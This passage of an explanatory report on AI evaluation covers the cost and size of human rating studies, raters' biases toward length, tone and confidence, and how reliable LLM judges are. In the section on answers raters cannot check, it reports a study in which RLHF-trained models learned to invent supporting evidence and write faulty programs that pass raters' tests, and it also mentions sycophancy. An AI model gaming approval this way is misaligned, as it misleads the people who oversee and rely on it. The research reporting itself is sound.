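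Both papers predate ChatGPT, and better models have probably made the problem harder. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, notes that texts from two good models may differ less often or more subtly, so evaluators need more judgements to tell them apart.

There is less recent evidence. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) still describes small human samples as a common reason for underpowered comparisons, but it cites the 2020 and 2021 papers for this. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites an audit in which only 16% of more than 400 papers on benchmarks reported any statistics. Most benchmarks don't use human raters, so the audit is weak evidence about the size of human evaluations, but it suggests that many AI researchers still don't ask whether chance could explain their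 results.

### Two thousand hours of translation

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports how many labels a large evaluation at the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) used and how long each label took. Most raters used Error Span Annotation (marking errors, then giving a score out of 100) on passages of roughly 100 words. The hours in the table are calculated from the published averages (labels multiplied by seconds per label). Agreement is the correlation between raters on passages they all scored.

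| Translation | Labels | Seconds each | Hours | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 7,740 | 100.7 | 217 | 7 | 0.51 |
| English–Chinese | 7,524 | 96.2 | 201 | 39 | 0.23 |
| Czech–German | 8,691 | 80.6 | 195 | 1 | – |
| English–Bhojpuri | 7,182 | 96.8 | 193 | 4 | 0.85 |
| English–Serbian | 7,828 | 88.5 | 192 | 4 | 0.57 |
| English–Estonian | 7,220 | 90.1 | 181 | 8 | 0.53 |
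| English–Japanese | 7,182 | 89.2 | 178 | 40 | 0.28 |
| English–Russian | 7,600 | 68.3 | 144 | 6 | 0.36 |
| English–Czech | 6,518 | 79.4 | 144 | 1 | – |
| English–Icelandic | 7,676 | 62.0 | 132 | 5 | 0.69 |
| English–Maasai | 7,030 | 56.9 | 111 | 4 | 0.17 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 8,550 | 36.1 | 86 | 7 | 0.35 |
| English–Arabic (Egyptian) | 7,562 | 40.3 | 85 | 3 | 0.96 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7,562 | 23.0 | 48 | 2 | 0.64 |

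The total is about 106,000 labels and 2,100 hours, or roughly one person's full-time work for a year. This excludes two other language pairs that used a different protocol, and the time spent recruiting raters and writing reference translations.

Kocmi and colleagues say that raters received a fair wage for their country, but give no pay rates. At the $12 an hour that SummEval's crowd raters earned, 2,100 hours would cost about $25,000. At $47 an hour, the average wage used in the figures for American professionals below, they would cost about $100,000. By comparison, translating the whole main test set with 14 LLMs cost the organisers an estimated $410.

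The money paid for 326 to 450 labels per system in each language pair, with two labels per passage, or about 190 passages in a typical pair. If the difference between two systems' scores had a variance of 400 per passage, as in the example above, 190 passages would be enough to detect a lead of about 4 points out of 100, before allowing for raters' leanings.

That allowance matters most where the panel was small. Two language pairs had only one rater each, so nobody can tell whether another reader of Czech or German would have ranked the systems in the same order. The Arabic panel's agreement of 0.96 is high, but it reflects the opinions of only three people. The 39 raters for Chinese agreed far less, yet their average may be a better guide to what other readers of Chinese would prefer.

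Taking longer did not clearly make raters more consistent. Raters of Chinese worked slowly but agreed much less than raters of Ukrainian, who worked fast, and Kocmi and colleagues found that neither speed nor the number of marked errors predicted agreement. Some of the differences in agreement may come from the quality of the translations. The best system for Maasai scored only 11.5 out of 100, and correlations tend to be low when nearly all the translations are bad. Quality can't be the whole explanation, since the Arabic and Chinese translations had similar numbers of errors.

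Even with this budget, people did not judge all 60 systems. The organisers used automatic metrics to choose about 18 for each language pair, with some places reserved for smaller open models. The rest kept their automatic rank as the official result. This is risky because the same automatic scores greatly overrated at least one system that people judged, and may have underrated others that people never saw.

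The organisers also used a word-overlap metric to find the half of the test passages on which the systems' translations differed most, and had people judge only those. This makes each label more informative, since comparing two nearly identical translations reveals little about which system is better. But the scores then cover only passages on which the systems differ most, and these may not be typical.

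They also dropped the usual quality checks because these used up labels and were not very reliable. Instead, every rater for a language scored the same control passages, and the agreement figures come from those scores.

### Expert work

Reading a translated paragraph takes about a minute, but a rater judging professional work may have to open a spreadsheet, check the calculations and compare the result with the client's instructions. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI evaluation, measured how much effort this takes. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their real work, such as legal documents, sales forecasts and engineering designs. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared models' work with a human professional's, without being told which was which.

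Comparisons took over an hour on average. An expert's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes, worth $86 at the median wage for the occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues think median wages understate what such experienced people cost. Later comparisons on the same task were presumably quicker because the expert had already read the files.

Each model produced three answers to each task, and three experts judged each answer, which makes 220 × 3 × 3 = 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, these would take another working year and cost about $94,000 in wages. At the first-time rate, they would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000. OpenAI tested seven models, and experts sometimes ranked several models' answers together, so the true figures per model could be lower.

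If all 1,980 comparisons were independent, the smallest detectable win rate would be about 53%. But three answers by one model to the same task tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses. If the answers and judgements for each task were perfectly correlated, there would be only 220 independent results, and the smallest detectable win rate would be about 59%. The real limit is between these two figures.

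The experts agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Coin tosses would agree 50% of the time, so this is modest agreement for carefully selected raters who spent an hour on each comparison. If all the disagreement were random error, the formula above suggests it would more than double the number of comparisons needed, though this is only a rough estimate because of the half credit for ties.

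*MKA* (2026), a later benchmark of professional tasks, reports 99.8% agreement between human raters on the same measure. However, its raters marked work as pass or fail on each of a list of specific criteria, which someone has to write first. Checking whether a report includes a cash-flow table leaves much less room for disagreement than deciding which of two reports is better. The measure also doesn't correct for chance, so agreement would be high anyway if nearly all the answers passed or nearly all failed.

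The next table combines the sample sizes with two prices. The lower price, 40 cents, is for a hypothetical crowd rater who earns $12 an hour and spends two minutes comparing short letters. The higher is the $86 for a first expert review. Both calculations assume that raters reverse the true preference a quarter of the time.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Short letters, crowd raters | Professional work, experts |
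|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 784 | $314 | $67,000 |
| 55% | 3,136 | $1,250 | $270,000 |
| 52% | 19,600 | $7,840 | $1.7 million |

Yang and colleagues' claim that human labels are costly is therefore hard to defend for short answers that ordinary readers can judge. Even in 2023, many laboratories could have afforded a few thousand dollars, although a broad comparison would require that sum for each kind of task and each pair of models. The claim is clearly right for expert work, where only a well-funded organisation could afford to detect small differences, and it might struggle to find enough qualified people.

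Using a cheaper model does not reduce the cost of judging its answers. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an analysis of the time AI saves, uses GDPval's figures to work out how much review limits the savings. An expert needs 404 minutes to do an average task and 109 minutes, or 27% as long, to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes to produce its draft. Even if the model worked instantly and every draft were acceptable, an expert who reviewed each one could complete tasks at most 3.7 times as fast as without the model.

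Others who adopted GDPval's tasks have avoided this expense by replacing the experts with LLMs. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of AI's energy use, used an LLM to compare the models' work with the professionals'. The testing company Artificial Analysis also used an LLM judge in the first version of its GDPval variant, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) reports several cases in which LLM graders cost less than a thousandth as much as non-expert people. Patwardhan and colleagues also released an automated grader because of the cost, but they still recommend human experts.

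### When only a few people can judge

For some answers, finding qualified judges can be a greater limit than money. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central question of a research paper that was not yet public. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of credit to write its own paper, which the researchers who wrote the original then reviewed as they would a conference submission. These reviewers had spent months on the same question, so they could tell whether the agent had made progress on it.

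Each review took days, which is one reason the study covered only two papers. Many laboratories can afford a few days of a researcher's time, but it is much harder to find researchers who have just answered a suitable question, have not yet published the answer and are willing to share it. Kirgis and colleagues rationed the reviewers' time as the WMT organisers did, by not sending them the agents' weaker pilot papers.

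The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Two failures out of two are weak evidence of how often the agents fail, since an agent that succeeded 75% of the time would still fail twice in a row about once in 16 attempts. The study is more convincing than that because the reviewers explained in detail what was wrong, the logs showed the agents giving up on promising ideas after small tests, and a run with a different model had many of the same problems. But this kind of evidence works best when the result is lopsided. If the next generation of agents writes papers that are nearly good enough, two reviews will not show whether they succeed a third of the time or half the time.

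Ordinary conference reviewers are easier to find, but their decisions are noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly one paper in four, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

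## What sways raters apart from the quality of the answer?

A study large enough to average out random mistakes can still pick the wrong model if its raters share a bias. Suppose model B writes the better letter for 55% of the housing charity's requests, but model A's letters are always longer. If raters pick the wrong letter a quarter of the time at random, B still wins 52.5% of comparisons. Now suppose instead that in a fifth of comparisons the rater simply picks the longer letter, and in the rest the rater judges correctly. A's win rate is then

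0.20 + 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.56

A wins 56% of comparisons, although it usually writes the worse letter. The table gives the chance that a study puts B first.

| Comparisons | Random errors | Shared preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 94% | under 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | practically zero |

With a shared bias, a small study might get the right answer by luck, but a large one almost never will.

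### Length, formatting and tone

Length is the easiest of these influences to measure. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat service that sometimes shows users two answers, hides the models' names and asks which answer they prefer. An answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) shorter than the other won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These users were judging answers to their own requests, and 89% had a college degree, so carelessness or lack of education is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But a longer answer may be more complete, so users who preferred it did not necessarily choose badly.

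Leaderboards try to separate length from quality by adjusting the ratings. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the group that then ran Chatbot Arena did this. It added terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model, which otherwise predicts each vote from the two models' ratings alone. The term for length starts from

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

LMSYS measures the difference in length between two answers as a share of their combined length, so 520 tokens against 500 is a tiny difference (0.02) and 40 against 20 is a large one (0.33). It then estimates the effect of length at the same time as the ratings. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, while those for lists, headings and bold text ranged from 0.019 to 0.031. If LMSYS scaled the differences in the usual way, so that one standard deviation equals 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally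 good rival would win about 56% of the time.

The adjustment lowered Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. On Scale AI's leaderboard, a similar adjustment moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth. Scale AI also found that users preferred answers that took longer to load. It suggested that people might take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but the slower models may have given better answers in ways that the adjustment didn't account for.

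The same doubt applies to length. A model that explains its reasoning step by step may write answers that are both longer and better, and the adjustment may then attribute some of the improvement to length. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it hoped to run randomised trials. Adjusting for length may keep wordy models from being overrated, but until someone runs such trials, it may also underrate thorough ones.

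Arena's *Sentiment Control* extended the adjustment to emoji and emotional tone, using an LLM to sort answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Adjusting for tone and other style features lowered the rank of an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and raised that of Claude 3.7. In a statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Developers can therefore raise a model's rank by tuning it to raters' shared tastes.

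These tastes are often reasonable. A book chapter on training models from human feedback, published by Manning, argues that style has real value to people. It attributes Llama 3's high Chatbot Arena scores to a more fun personality, and says that users gain something if training makes models more fun. A tenant who finds a warm, clearly laid-out letter easier to use, for example, has a good reason to prefer it. Tastes also depend on the request. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time on Arena, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. In August 2025, Arena stopped adjusting its search leaderboard for style by default, because style affected votes differently there.

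One way to tell a preference from an error is to ask whether the rater would make the same choice if she knew what had swayed her. A rater who learns that she chose the longer letter may say she wanted the extra detail, but if she learns that its confident tone distracted her from a made-up law, she will probably change her mind. Even a preference that passes this test may not be the user's, since the rater doesn't have to send the letter. A company choosing a chatbot for people to enjoy may therefore want the unadjusted ranking, while a charity that will rewrite every letter in its own style may want the adjusted one.

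### Confidence that hides mistakes

A preference for a confident tone is harder to defend, because the tone can make raters miss errors they would care about. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Separate groups of crowd raters marked errors, scored overall quality and judged assertiveness in a total of 1,500 answers. The researchers carefully checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rates. The crowd missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers.

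By the researchers' count, the cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than answers written without any instruction about tone, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Yet crowd raters thought they contained more. Assertiveness also correlated with quality scores (0.68), although some of this may arise because good answers tend to sound confident. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased. They also tested models from 2023, so the effect may be larger or smaller today.

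Raters' overall opinion of an answer can also affect which errors they see. In another part of the study, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to the wrong question. Raters marked these answers down for factual accuracy as well as relevance, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. They agreed fairly well about factual errors, at 0.64 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement, so measuring agreement would do little to reveal these problems.

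In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji tested the same weakness by deliberately writing flaws into answers. Raters favoured answers with factual errors over answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Grammatical mistakes are easier to notice than false claims for a rater who doesn't already know the facts.

Raters may also favour answers that agree with them. According to Hosking and colleagues, a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues found that training models on human preferences can sacrifice truthfulness for sycophancy. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, point out that Sharma and colleagues' tests with people used a model explicitly instructed to deceive them. The tests therefore show that people can fall for such answers, but they don't measure how often ordinary answers mislead people this way. Evidence from real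 use comes from the users who preferred OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. The effect is presumably stronger when users rate answers to their own requests, because a hired rater may not share the opinion that the answer flatters.

### Expectations about the product

People's opinions of a model also depend on what they have heard about it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six GPT or Claude models. Participants first read a page that introduced a model by name, with its release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of them read about the model they would actually use, a third about a stronger one, and a third about a weaker one. They then used their assigned model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

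Before the tasks, people who expected a stronger model than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who expected a weaker one. The gap narrowed but didn't close after they used the model. On the acronym task, people who expected a stronger model sent more and shorter messages, and their submissions were closer to the model's wording.

Morabito and colleagues had GPT-5 score the finished work against a rubric, and human raters checked some of the scores. The work was better when the model was more capable, but the description made no clear difference. The quality of a participant's work did not predict how their opinion of the model changed. Whether the model had met their expectations predicted that change much better.

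The study's title overstates the result. GPT-5's scores correlated with the human raters' scores at only about 0.30, roughly the same as the human raters' scores correlated with each other. A measure this noisy could hide a moderate link between quality and opinion. The link between exceeded expectations and improved opinion is also not surprising, because people who say that a model exceeded their expectations are already close to saying that their opinion of it has risen.

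Morabito and colleagues also conclude that votes on public leaderboards partly measure expectations. Their participants thought they knew which model they were using, but Arena hides model names until after the vote, so the result applies more directly to customer surveys and in-product ratings, where users can see the brand.

### Ratings checked against what happened

Forecasting lets researchers compare people's opinion of a text with a fact that doesn't depend on opinion. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Participants gave probabilities for political and economic events, and many wrote a rationale that briefly explained their reasoning. In the final season, other forecasters who had already made forecasts on the same questions rated some of these rationales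 from 1 to 5 for usefulness, following a checklist of good forecasting practice. The raters didn't see the accompanying probabilities.

Karvetski and colleagues scored each forecast by its squared error, (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. They compared this error with that of the median of other people's recent forecasts. If someone gave an event an 80% chance and it happened, the error is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the median forecast was 60%, its error is 0.16, so the forecaster did better by 0.12.

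Raters strongly favored longer rationales, although length was almost useless for identifying accurate forecasts. In the final sample of 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales, the average rating had a correlation of 0.62 with length (measured as the square root of the word count) but only 0.07 with accuracy. The correlation between length and accuracy was −0.03.

Individual raters agreed weakly. Among 850 pairs of raters who had both rated at least 100 of the same rationales, the average kappa was 0.24 and the average correlation was 0.33. But each rationale had about 11 ratings, and by the Spearman–Brown formula, their average would have a reliability of about 0.85. Random disagreement between raters therefore explains little of the weak link with accuracy. Length alone accounts for about 38% of the variance in the average ratings.

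Luck explains part of this, because even a perfectly judged 80% forecast fails one time in five, so no assessment of a rationale could predict the accuracy of a single forecast very well. But the rationales contained more information than the raters used. Karvetski and colleagues had an LLM score each rationale for reasoning patterns, such as the use of statistics or signs of confirmation bias, and combined the scores into a prediction that correlated with accuracy at 0.23. The comparison favours this method, because the researchers chose its weights using results from earlier seasons, whereas the raters applied a fixed checklist.

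The raters mostly noticed the right features but gave them the wrong weights. They tended to rate factual, concrete reasoning higher and gut feeling lower, and accuracy followed the same pattern. When Karvetski and colleagues considered all the features together, extreme confidence was the strongest predictor of accuracy, and it predicted lower accuracy. It had almost no weight in predicting the ratings, for which length was the strongest predictor. Ratings also separated the worst rationales from the rest better than they separated good from very good.

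Ratings were more strongly correlated with accuracy when averaged over many rationales by the same person, with a correlation of 0.40 among the 141 forecasters who had at least ten rated rationales. In a second dataset, with 42,809 rationales and questions that resolved in 2025, raters judged how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecasts. These ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, slightly higher than the 0.16 for the LLM-based method, but a correlation of 0.53 with length. The link between ratings and accuracy is therefore not always as weak as it was in the tournament, but raters preferred longer rationales in both datasets.

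These results may not transfer directly to LLM answers, because people wrote the rationales. The raters were also judging usefulness, not accuracy, and a long rationale full of facts can help a reader even if its writer drew the wrong conclusion from them. The raters may therefore have judged usefulness correctly, but the study shows that a high rating can be very weak evidence that a conclusion is right.

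### Answers that raters can't check in time

Training a model on human approval can make these problems worse, because it rewards answers whose errors raters miss. Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks that have correct answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and computing and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

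Wen and colleagues trained two reading models with reward models that predicted human judgements, one based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's assessments of similar arguments. The programming model got a reward when its program passed the two simplest tests available. They chose this reward because the students mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

| Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
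|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes (reading) | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Assessments of arguments (reading) | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Two simple tests (programming) | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' real accuracy barely changed. With one of the reading models, raters did worse than chance. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that still passed the raters' tests.

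The programming result follows partly from the study's design, because rewarding a model for passing two simple tests does little to train it to do more. The reading results are more convincing because the rewards came from real human judgements. However, all the models were small, and the study used only one time limit for each task, so it can't show how much a longer limit would reduce the problem.

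People may be unable to check some answers fully, even with unlimited time. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) deals with questions that people can neither answer nor fully check, and proposes that they judge only specific alleged errors. One model writes a question and its own answer, and other models look for mistakes in that answer. If the answer holds up, another model answers the question, and the first model either accepts the new answer or points to an error. A panel of LLMs rules on each alleged error, and people decide if the panel is not unanimous. People can sometimes check whether one step in a 50-page proof follows from the last even when they can't check the whole proof.

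Marro and colleagues tested the method on mathematics with eight LLMs. The scores were stable and correlated with other measures of the models' ability. But an answer that survives criticism may contain an error that no critic found, and a false criticism could still persuade people. The method also depends on errors that someone can point to, which Marro and colleagues note are often missing in subjective evaluation. A critic could point to a made-up law in the tenant's letter, but could not prove that the letter is too timid.

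### Raters who secretly use LLMs

Some labels that researchers count as human may come from an LLM. *Beyond Probabilities* cites 2023 work by Veselovsky and colleagues for the claim that crowd raters increasingly rely on LLMs. Raters who use the same LLM can make the same mistakes instead of independent ones. If two raters each make independent mistakes a quarter of the time, they agree on 62.5% of comparisons. If both copy the same chatbot, which is also wrong a quarter of the time, they agree on every comparison but are no more accurate. The charity would see better agreement and might conclude that its labels had improved.

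It is hard to tell how many raters use LLMs. Morabito and colleagues used a button that only software could see, hidden keywords and attention checks to detect automated or low-effort participation. They replaced ten people to keep their sample at 162. This figure doesn't measure LLM use, because it includes people who were careless, and the checks could miss someone who consulted a chatbot on a phone.

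### How much the countermeasures help

Hiding the models' names is easy and should remove most of the effect of reputation. Users who asked a model its name cast less than 4% of Arena's votes in July 2025, and Arena discards those votes. Users might also recognise a model from its style, and Morabito and colleagues consider it an open question how much anonymity helps. Hiding names can't remove the influence of length or confidence, because those are part of the answer.

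Asking raters to score factual accuracy separately seems to do little unless they also check the facts. Wu and Aji found that scoring each quality separately significantly improved LLM judges' ratings, especially on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowd ratings. Hosking and colleagues' crowd raters missed factual errors even when asked specifically about them. Checking the facts may help more. Graduate students who fact-checked Chatbot Arena answers gave GPT-4 Turbo a larger lead than users did, though fact-checking may not be the only reason.

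Rubrics and expertise don't guarantee better labels either. The tournament forecasters had experience and a checklist, but their ratings were at least as closely related to length as those in the second dataset, where raters judged only helpfulness. The two groups rated different texts, so this is not a fair test of the checklist. Length would probably affect ratings less if raters used a list of specific pass-or-fail criteria instead of a single mark out of five. Wen and colleagues' raters had relevant skills, practised on examples and earned more for correct decisions, but still accepted many wrong answers. Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained and motivated raters could partly solve the problem, but they didn't test this.

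Giving raters more time looks more promising, although the evidence is indirect. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the answer key for Wen and colleagues' reading questions, so careful readers could settle questions that raters often got wrong in three minutes. But at $12 an hour, the $1,250 that pays for about 3,100 two-minute comparisons pays for only about 210 half-hour ones. In the charity's example, where B is better for 55% of requests, the two-minute comparisons would almost never put B first overall, because the raters share a preference for length. If half an hour of reading removed that bias and all other errors, a set of 210 comparisons would put B first overall about 92% of the time.

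## Can a language model replace the human rater?

The housing charity would pay $6 at crowd rates for a person to spend half an hour carefully comparing two letters. An LLM judge could compare them in seconds for less than a cent. Whether the charity should accept the judge's verdict depends on how closely such judges agree with people, and on whether agreement with people is the right test.

### How an LLM judge works

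The charity writes a prompt that contains the tenant's request, the letter or letters to judge, the criteria, and the format for the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes model judges that, like human raters, either mark a single answer or compare two. In both cases, the prompt can include a reference answer.

Scoring each letter separately takes fewer judgments than comparing letters in pairs when there are many models. With 20 models, the charity needs 20 marks per request but 190 comparisons to cover every pair. However, separate marks may not reflect small differences between letters, and they tend to shift when the charity changes judges.

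The order in which two answers are shown can affect which one a model prefers. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then asked three language models to compare the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude v1 24%, and most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. In a large evaluation, shuffling the order requires only one run per comparison and stops the bias from favouring either model overall.

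A judge that marks from 1 to 5 may give most letters a 4, which makes them hard to rank. Evaluators can get a finer score from the model's token probabilities. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for each token that could come next. If the probabilities of "3", "4" and "5" are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the expected mark is

3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.3 = 4.2

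A language model judge can score a letter by averaging the possible marks, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If marks of 3, 4 and 5 have probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the letter scores 3.8. Two letters can therefore get different scores even if the most likely mark for both is 4. G-EVAL, the 2023 method for scoring summaries, uses this calculation. If a provider hides the probabilities, evaluators can estimate them by asking the judge for a mark many times.

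Zheng and colleagues also found that judges could mistake length for quality. They took 23 answers containing a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list, which added no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time. GPT-4 and Claude v1 also seemed to favour their own answers, though there was too little data to be sure. On mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 tests. This fell to 3 when it first solved the problem itself and used that solution as a reference.

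### The early evidence

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, gave several LLMs and three English teachers the same instructions for rating 400 short stories, half written by people and half by GPT-2, an early language model. The teachers, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 (an InstructGPT model) all rated the human-written stories higher for grammar, cohesion, likability and relevance. Two weaker models did not clearly rate either group higher.

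Agreement on individual stories was much weaker. Kendall's tau between text-davinci-003's ratings and the teachers' average ranged from 0.12 to 0.43, depending on the quality being rated and whether a human or GPT-2 wrote the stories. Some of this weakness came from disagreement among the teachers. Krippendorff's alpha for their likability ratings was 0.08 on the human stories and negative on GPT-2's, so no judge could have matched their average closely. The study provides good evidence that an LLM could distinguish two very different sources, but little evidence about whether it could pick the better of two good stories.

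To test judges on chatbot answers, Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, 80 questions that each have a follow-up, and collected answers from six models. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. The table shows how often they agreed on the first part of each question.

| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |
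| Without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |

The paper's best-known claim, that GPT-4 agrees with people over 80% of the time, comes from the second row. That row leaves out ties and comparisons in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. Only 859 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a person remain. On the follow-up questions with ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 67% of the time. Either way, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, but the 85% in the second row covers only the clearer cases.

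Many of the comparisons were also easy, because the models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which was not trained as a chatbot. With ties left out, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% for the most evenly matched pairs of models to nearly 100% for the most mismatched. The leading models of 2026 are close in quality, so the 70% figure is probably a better guide to how well GPT-4 would rank them.

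### What newer studies found

Dev and colleagues at RAND compared LLM graders with experts on four sets of open-ended work. They measured error as the average difference between a grader's mark and the experts' mark, as a percentage of the marking scale. GPT-4.1, given the whole rubric in one prompt, had an error of 13% on school essays, 12% on biology answers, 10% on responses to harmful requests and 4% on records of AI agents ordering DNA. The study's headline result is that this method reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with weaker automated graders, not with people.

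Three administrative assistants marked essays and three research assistants marked biology answers for comparison with GPT-4.1. The assistants' average error was about 16% on the essays and 19% on the biology answers. After adjusting for differences between individual graders, Dev and colleagues estimated GPT-4.1's advantage at 3 percentage points on essays and 1.5 on biology, though the biology difference could easily be due to chance. They calculated that the essay study could reliably detect only gaps of about 3.5 points or more. The results suggest that GPT-4.1 was about as accurate as these six non-experts, but they are weak evidence that it was better.

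The difference in cost was much clearer. Each assistant took about five hours to mark 47 essays, which cost $300, while GPT-4.1 took ten seconds and cost $0.19. At typical crowd rates, people would cost more than 400 times as much as GPT-4.1. These figures leave out the cost of the expert marks needed to check GPT-4.1's grading. More elaborate prompts often gave worse results. When an LLM rewrote the rubric for harmful responses, GPT-4.1's error rose from 10% to 44%.

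Results for translation were less favourable to LLMs. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, used the Error Span Annotation scores from WMT25. They measured how well the raters' scores agreed, then replaced each rater in turn with an LLM and measured agreement again. The table shows how many of the 44 combinations of language pair and text type had each result.

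| Judge | People agreed more | Judge agreed more | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 23 | 6 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28 | 3 | 13 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32 | 3 | 9 |

The last column is weak evidence that LLMs can replace people. A study with too little data can miss a difference, and Almaghout and colleagues did not test whether the two levels of agreement were equivalent. An LLM can also match people because they barely agree with each other. Almost all the agreement figures were below 0.667, a common minimum for even tentative conclusions.

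The judges were especially poor at finding minor errors. This matters because the best translation systems make few serious errors, so minor ones increasingly determine which system is better.

Jiang and colleagues found a similar weakness in LLM judges on open-ended requests. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 human votes on each of 500 pairs of answers, then compared these ratings and votes with scores from four LLM judges, including GPT-4o. The judges' scores were less closely correlated with people's when the answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them.

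Part of this drop may be a statistical effect, because correlations, like the intraclass correlation, tend to fall when answers differ less in quality. Disagreement among raters also makes the average of 25 ratings noisier. Comparing the model judges with one held-out person on the same answers would be a good way to test whether the models had particular difficulty with them. Even if the whole drop is statistical, a judge's score is less informative when answers are close in quality, which is also when it takes the most human labels to tell which is better.

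A judge may also give different verdicts when asked the same question again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compare two good answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict for the same question. This rate was zero or close to zero for more than a quarter of the questions, but over 20% for another 28%. It took 11 runs for the majority verdict to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time. The test was deliberately hard, as the judges' average marks for the two sets of answers were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

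Repeating a judgement removes only random variation. In Yagubyan's study, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. A judge can also be consistently wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Llama 3 8B gave 97% of answers the same mark in all three runs and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92%, but their marks correlated with people's at only 0.28 and 0.34. Noise in the human labels cannot explain this, because the nine raters' marks correlated with each other at 0.97 on average. Llama also overrated the answers by an average of 23 points out of 100.

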